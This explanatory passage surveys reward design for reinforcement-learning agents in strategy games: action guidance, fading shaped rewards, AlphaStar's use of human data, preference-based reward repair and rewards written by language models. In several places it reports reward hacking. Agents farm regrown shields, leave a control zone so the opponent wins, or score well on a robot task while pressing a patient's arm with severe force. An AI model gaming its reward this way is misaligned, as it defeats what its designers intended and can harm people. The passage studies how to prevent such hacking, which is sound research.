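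Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that deep reinforcement learning still struggles badly when rewards are rare, but that environments with rare rewards are not all alike. For strategy games, the most useful way to distinguish them is by how often an untrained agent wins. If it wins a share p of its matches, the chance of at least one win in n matches is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

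| Untrained agent's win rate | At least one win in 100 matches | At least one win in 1,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

The top row shows the agent with macro-actions against level 7. An agent in the bottom row would play 100,000 matches on average before its first win. More computing power lets it play more matches, but ten times as many matches bring only ten times as many wins. A better set of actions can raise the win rate from practically nothing to 3%. It also leaves fewer decisions per match, so it is easier to learn which ones led to the win.

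Training against an easier opponent can also raise the initial win rate. Pang and colleagues found that agents improved little when they trained against level 7 from the start, and did better after practice against levels 2 and 5. But such a curriculum can also hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues continued training the level-7 agent against the cheating levels, the results were disappointing, and at some levels the agent got worse. Training from scratch worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cheating opponents were too different from the earlier ones. However, a trained agent adapted quickly to a map 50% larger, where learning from scratch was slow.

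Self-play automatically provides an opponent of the right strength, but two untrained agents may be unable to find each other's bases. Every match is then a draw, and the win/loss reward is always 0. CodeCraft's tiny starting maps solved this problem, and a designer who uses self-play with a win/loss reward will probably need something similar.

The direct reward also needs longer training. In StarCraft II, agents trained on it learned more slowly at first, even where they ended up ahead, so a designer with time for only a short training run may be better off with a shaped reward. For the same reason, an experiment that stops early will favour the shaped reward, while one that trains a strong learner for longer is more likely to reveal a loophole in it.

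The quality of the alternative reward matters as much as these conditions. CodeCraft's reward was a strong alternative because it counted both armies and subtracted the agent's losses. A reward that can be earned repeatedly for the same shield is much weaker, at least for an agent capable of exploiting it.

Before any training, a designer can check the most important condition by having the agent play 1,000 matches at random against its first opponent, with the same actions it will have in training, and counting the wins. If there are 30, the win/loss reward is worth trying first. If there are none, an easier opponent, a smaller map or macro-actions may produce some without changing what the agent is ultimately rewarded for.

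## Using intermediate rewards without making them the goal

When an untrained agent almost never wins, the designer needs some other reward to get learning started. The designer can remove that reward before training ends, and the agent that eventually plays the matches may never need to receive it.

### A separate agent for the shaped reward

Huang and Ontañón designed action guidance, a method that trains two agents together in µRTS. The main agent learns only from the direct reward, such as the result of the match, while an auxiliary agent learns from a shaped reward. Both agents observe the same state and choose from the same orders.

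1. At each step, the program gives control to the auxiliary agent with probability ε and to the main agent otherwise.
2. For an initial period, ε is 0.95. Once the auxiliary agent has learned to harvest, build and fight, the main agent can learn from matches in which those things happen.
3. Both agents learn from the same matches. The program scores each match with the shaped reward for the auxiliary agent and with the direct reward for the main one.
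4. During a handover period, ε falls steadily, usually to zero, and the main agent takes over.

Early on, the main agent learns mostly from orders it didn't choose. To correct for this, the program weights each order by how likely the main agent was to give it, compared with the agent in control:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{control}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the main agent would have given an order with probability 0.1 and the auxiliary agent gave it with probability 0.5, the weight is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. An exact correction multiplies the weights over the whole match, which makes it very unstable. Over 100 steps, weights of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and weights of 1.1 to about 14,000. Huang and Ontañón instead correct each step separately and limit the effect of weights far from 1, which is less exact but more stable.

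The main agent's best policy is the one that maximizes the direct reward, no matter which events the shaped reward counts. Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy, but it restricts the form of the extra reward. Neither method guarantees that the agent will find that policy.

### What action guidance achieved

Huang and Ontañón tested the method on three tasks, with ten training runs for each version. In the first task, the direct reward was +1 for each valid attack order, and the auxiliary agent also earned a reward for approaching the enemy base. The second was the unit-building task described earlier, with a direct reward of +1 for each combat unit. The third was a full match against a bot that gave random orders, with the win/loss result as the direct reward. The auxiliary agent's reward in the third task was the one that gives 7 for a combat unit and 5 for a win.

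The table gives the average direct reward and its spread across runs. In the "long" version, the auxiliary agent dominated for 2 million steps and the handover took 7 million. In the "short" version, these phases took 0.8 million and 1 million steps. In the "half" version, ε fell only to 0.5, so the auxiliary agent kept making half the decisions.

| Training | Attack orders | Combat units | Match result |
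|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Guidance, long | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, long, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, short | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Guidance, short, with skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
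| Guidance, half | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Guidance, half, with skipping | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

"Skipping" means an agent ignores any batch of play without reward. Huang and Ontañón added skipping because the main agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful, and they suspected that too many batches without reward made its policy settle too early. The results were inconclusive. Skipping rescued the short version in the unit-building task but hurt the long one, and it didn't help agents trained on the direct reward alone.

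Some of the averages combine successful runs with complete failures. Ten runs would give exactly 3.30 ± 5.04 if three reached 11 and seven reached 0. The short version's 2.95 ± 4.48 fits the same pattern, with three runs producing about ten units and seven producing none. A designer who trained only one agent could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about either method.

In full matches, the best guided version averaged 0.52, compared with 0.08 for shaping. The standard error of that difference is about 0.13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the ten runs. But that version was the best of six, and without skipping it did about as well as shaping. Both short versions did no better than the win/loss reward alone. The opponent was also very weak, and an average of 0.52 could mean winning only about half the matches and drawing the rest.

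The recorded matches show a clearer difference in style. One agent trained on the shaped reward had workers, a barracks and combat units but still hadn't won at tick 6,000 of the game clock, while a guided agent was about to win at tick 440. With γ = 0.99 and ten ticks per decision, discounting back to the start of the match reduces a win at tick 440 to 64% of its full value and a win at tick 6,000 to 0.24%, so rewarding only the result strongly favors early wins. The main agents in the best version almost always learned to rush with workers. Huang and Ontañón left stronger opponents for future work, and the competition-level µRTS agent they helped train a year later used a shaped reward.

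In the unit-building task, agents trained on the shaped reward produced about as many units as the best guided agents, but only after harvesting every resource on the map. In the recorded matches, the guided agent had three units at tick 890, while the shaped agent had three at tick 1,410. The guided agent harvested and built at the same time, which would leave it better prepared for an early attack.

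The shaped reward doesn't favour this delay. Postponing a unit by 520 ticks, or 52 decisions, reduces its discounted reward from 7 to about 4.2, while ordering the unit delays harvesting by only one decision. The delay therefore looks like poor learning. Huang and Ontañón's explanation is that harvesting rewards are easy to find, so agents exploit them first and look for others when the resources run out.

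Guidance can pass such habits on to the main agent. In the long version with skipping, the main agents also harvested everything before building units, although they never received a reward for harvesting. A longer handover makes the main agent more likely to find the direct reward at all, but also more likely to copy the auxiliary agent's way of reaching it. The half version did reasonably well on all three tasks, but half of its decisions still come from an agent that pursues the shaped reward.

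### Fading the shaped reward out

A simpler approach uses one agent and gradually reduces the shaped part of its reward:

$$r = r_{\text{direct}} + c\,r_{\text{shaped}},$$

where c falls from 1 to 0 over the course of training. Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, notes that JaxMARL, the library that contains SMAX, does this by default for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

The SMAC example with five nearly dead Zealots shows how fading changes the incentive. If c multiplies the rewards for damage and kills but not the one for winning, killing the Zealots immediately is better than waiting 30 steps for their shields to regrow when

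$$100c+200 > 258.9c+147.9,$$

which means c below about 0.33. The incentive to farm thus disappears well before the shaped reward does.

The agent still has to unlearn the habit of retreating from wounded enemies. If it almost always retreats, it will rarely try killing them and may not discover that this now earns more. But if c is reduced too early, an agent that can't yet win always gets the same win/loss reward and has little to learn from. Reducing c only as the win rate rises avoids this better than a fixed timetable.

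Changing the reward during training also interferes with potential-based shaping, whose guarantee assumes a fixed potential. If c changes between one step and the next, the potentials of the states in between no longer cancel. What remains at each step is

$$\gamma^{t+1}(c_t-c_{t+1})\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

When c falls during a match, the leftover is a small extra reward for being in a state with high potential. Changing c only between matches avoids this.

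Some learning methods, such as QMIX, also keep a memory of old matches and train on them repeatedly. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the reward weights change, the rewards stored in that memory still reflect the old ones. In their experiments, a language model chose the weights of a potential and could change them before every episode. On Simple Spread, a task in which three agents must each cover a landmark, QMIX succeeded in 74.4% of episodes without shaping but in only 15.2% with these changes. Success rose to 86.7% when each update moved the weights only a fifth of the way to their new values, and to 84.1% when the weights were held fixed for long phases.

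The weights changed only between episodes, so the potentials still cancelled within each episode as the agents played it. The replayed matches are therefore a more likely cause than the broken cancellation. VDN, which also uses a replay memory, fell much less, from 80.0% to 75.2%, so the size of the drop depends on the learner.

A slow fade is much more gradual than these changes. The memory held 5,000 episodes, so if c fell evenly from 1 to 0 over 50,000 episodes, the oldest and newest rewards in memory would differ in weight by only 0.1. A designer can avoid even this difference by storing the direct and shaped rewards separately and recombining them with the current c.

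Abruptly changing the reward weights late in training may be riskier. Keddouri and colleagues took an agent that succeeded 80% of the time and trained it for 5,000 more episodes with one of three new sets of reward weights. In all three cases, its success rate fell to between 0% and 0.5%. None of the runs kept the old weights, so restarting the training may itself have caused the drop.

### How AlphaStar used human play

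AlphaStar's developers took much of their early guidance from people instead of from rewards for mining or damage. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained its networks to predict the actions in human replays. This alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then aimed to maximise the win rate against a mixture of opponents, with two further signals from human data:

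- In some of the training, the agent was given a summary of the strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and earned a reward for following it. A reward like this, which exists only to help training, is a pseudo-reward.
- The agent incurred a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the network trained on replays.

These signals address a weakness of learning from wins alone. Suppose an agent fights well with ground units and has never used aircraft. Its first clumsy attempts to use them will lower its win rate, and it will need thousands of well-chosen orders to learn what aircraft can do. A reward for following a human plan that includes aircraft gives it an incentive to keep using them while it learns.

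The researchers measured how much each signal contributed in a simplified setting with one map, one race and shorter training. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in bot scores 418.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Replays only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Replays, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
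| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy summaries | 1,540 |

By the Elo formula, the agent with the penalty would score about 90% against the one without it, and an agent that also used strategy summaries would score about 69% against the one with only the penalty. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on ordinary shaped rewards, so it doesn't show whether human data works better than those rewards.

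Both signals can conflict with winning. An agent can earn the pseudo-reward by following a plan that is wrong for the match, and the penalty discourages good moves that people don't make. But an agent can't easily keep collecting that pseudo-reward, because the plan ends. The agents also trained without an assigned strategy, and they were free to choose their own in the matches against people. They ranked above 99.8% of ranked players, so the penalty evidently didn't limit them to the skill level of the replays.

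Few other games have such a large collection of human matches. Huang and Ontañón suggest action guidance as an alternative to starting from replays, though their evidence comes from a far smaller game.

### Repairing a reward after it fails

A designer who discovers that an agent is farming a reward usually edits the reward by hand and trains again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (2025). It keeps the original proxy reward and learns a correction g for each transition, meaning each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows:

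1. The designer supplies the proxy reward and a reference policy, which needn't be very good.
2. The program trains an agent on the proxy reward plus the current correction, which is zero at first.
3. It pairs trajectories from this agent with trajectories from the reference policy.
4. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better.
5. The program adjusts the correction to fit all the answers so far, and returns to step 2.

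The program assumes that people prefer the trajectory with the higher return, with some random error. If the corrected returns of two trajectories are G₁ and G₂, the assumed probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88% chance.

Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the method adds two rules of thumb. If the original proxy ranked a pair of trajectories correctly, the correction should stay close to zero for both. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the correction should stay close to zero for the better trajectory, so the program lowers the worse one's reward instead of raising the better one's. The second rule suits proxies that give too much reward to the wrong things, which is how most known cases of reward hacking arise. The method weakens both rules over successive rounds, in case the proxy has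 other faults.

The invented strategy-game reward from earlier gave 275 points to a match spent farming shields and 217 to a quick win. If the quick win came from the reference policy and a person preferred it, the correction would have to subtract more than 58 points from the farming match, ideally from the points earned by damaging regrown shields. Because the correction is calculated from one transition at a time, it can target those points only if the state includes whether a shield has regrown.

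Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks where reward hacking is known to occur: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative on all four, including methods that learned a whole reward function from preferences. It also outperformed the reference policy on all four. After two rounds of corrections, it was already well ahead of the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it tied with one of them. It still matched or beat them when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

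These results are averages over three training runs. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error. None of the tasks was a strategy game. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so a repaired reward can still be hacked.

The researchers also proved that if a new round leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free answers about every pair of trajectories the two policies could produce, which are impossible to get in a game the size of StarCraft.

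In a strategy game, a program could answer most of the questions by checking who won. Human answers would be more useful where the match result is misleading. A person who saw SMAC agents leave their control zone and let the built-in AI win could rate that match below an ordinary defeat.

### Deriving the reward from objectives

Shi and Knox try to prevent such failures with their framework, which starts from the designer's fundamental objectives. The designer lists measurable outcomes for these objectives and draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which. Each outcome has a weight that reflects how hard it is to measure or use. The reward must cover every outcome that matters, either directly or by covering all its causes. Finding the set of outcomes with the lowest total weight that does this is equivalent to finding the minimum cut between two points in a network, which standard algorithms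 do quickly.

Suppose a designer draws a diagram in which each player's minerals determine that player's army, and the two armies determine who wins. The designer scores how hard each quantity is to use in a reward. The invented scores are 1 for the agent's minerals, 3 for its army, 8 for the enemy's minerals (which the fog hides), 4 for the enemy's army and 10 for victory. The lowest-scoring reward that covers both players uses the agent's minerals and the enemy's army, for a total of 5. This reward would encourage the agent to hoard minerals, because the designer left the decision to spend them out of the diagram.

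If the designer adds spending decisions to the diagram at a cost of 5, the lowest-cost reward counts both armies, at a cost of 7. This reward resembles the CodeCraft reward that outperformed a win-only reward. But the armies' positions and orders also affect who wins, and adding those could easily make victory the lowest-cost choice. How well the method works therefore depends on how completely the diagram covers what affects who wins.

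When the program asks the designer to choose between two invented trajectories, it picks the pair so that the answer rules out about half the remaining combinations of weights. Ten answers therefore leave about a thousandth of them. The answers can never contradict each other, because each question concerns only combinations that are still possible, but a single mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right weights. Shi and Knox present the method and its mathematics but haven't trained any agents with it.

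### Why trial and error overfits

Most designers use trial and error instead of either method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward's success depends on the algorithm and settings. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the goal. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

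The rankings were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. With one reward function, agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. In a smaller test with 107 functions and four learning algorithms, the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. Only one pair of algorithms had the same best reward function, which was the goal itself.

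In a second study, 30 practitioners had an hour to train the best agent they could. All the available algorithms could learn from the direct reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it. The final rewards of 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under the reward did worse at the goal in at least one layout of the game. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm.

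People wrote faulty rewards mainly because they rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reasonable-sounding ranking is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, and never risk the walk to the food. The reward made drinking a goal in itself rather than a means to eating. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

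Booth and colleagues studied only one small game, so their percentages may not carry over to StarCraft. But experiments that compare rewards in strategy games have the same problem, as Winter's did in CodeCraft.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In the usual procedure, popularized by a system called Eureka, a language model reads the game's code and writes several reward functions as programs. Another program trains an agent on each, and the language model revises the best reward function using the training statistics.

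Urgun applied a more elaborate version to SMAX, the StarCraft-style benchmark, and judged the rewards by win rate. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol could read the source code, analyse recorded battles and run trial trainings. It wrote six candidate rewards while working with three kinds of battle. A fixed rule, not the language model, then selected the reward that improved the win rate most on average. Urgun froze that reward and used it to train new agents for two battles that the language model had never seen. The table gives the average win rate over the two.

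| Source of the intermediate rewards | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SMAX's built-in reward for damage | 51.0% |
| Language model, Eureka-style feedback | 79.2% |
| Language model, fixed training reports | 84.2% |
| Language model, free choice of evidence | 89.9% |

The Eureka-style reward did better than the built-in reward on average, but worse in one of the two battles. In that battle, with ten units of random types on each side, agents trained on it won 70.8% of games, compared with 74.6% for agents trained on the built-in reward. Its entire advantage came from the other battle, ten marines against eleven, where the averages imply that it raised the win rate from about 27% to about 88%.

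The built-in reward is also a modest baseline. Urgun kept all shaped rewards constant throughout training, so the comparison doesn't show how well fading out the damage reward would have worked. Damage in SMAX is permanent, so the comparison also doesn't test whether the language model would have avoided shield farming.

Keddouri and colleagues also measured win rates in a StarCraft-style battle with three marines on each side. A small language model set the weights of five hand-written features. The agents won 98.8% of battles without shaping, 99.9% with smoothed weights and 96.4% with constantly changing weights. The win rate without shaping left almost no room for improvement, and the experiment had no version with hand-set weights, so it provides little evidence about the language model's contribution. Neither this study nor Urgun's involved full matches with an economy.

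In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) let language models propose changes to the shaping reward during training. Their program briefly trains some copies of the agents with the proposed change and others without it. It accepts the change only if the direct reward improves and the improvement looks stable. They used this for cooperative foraging tasks, but a designer working on StarCraft could test each step of a fade the same way.

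Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used a program to measure a reward's incentives before training. Starting from a recorded moment in a game of Overcooked, the program tries a useful or useless action, tries doing nothing instead, and checks which the reward favours. A language model then revises the reward terms that favour the wrong choice. They also found that, in a kitchen where one cook had to pass ingredients to another, the cooks learned to cooperate when they shared the reward for each rewarded step, but not when only the cook who performed the step received it.

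All these studies selected or evaluated rewards by success at the task, which prevents a language model from approving its own work. But the measure of success can be faulty too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automated methods on simulated robots, and two of its authors watched and rated the results. Of the 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

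A win rate has the same weakness, as the control-zone exploit in SMAC showed. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes how human feedback helped with a similar problem in a racing game. Some agents trained on model-written rewards beat GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. The average result was markedly worse without human feedback, probably because many agents collided or left the track more than sportsmanship rules allowed.
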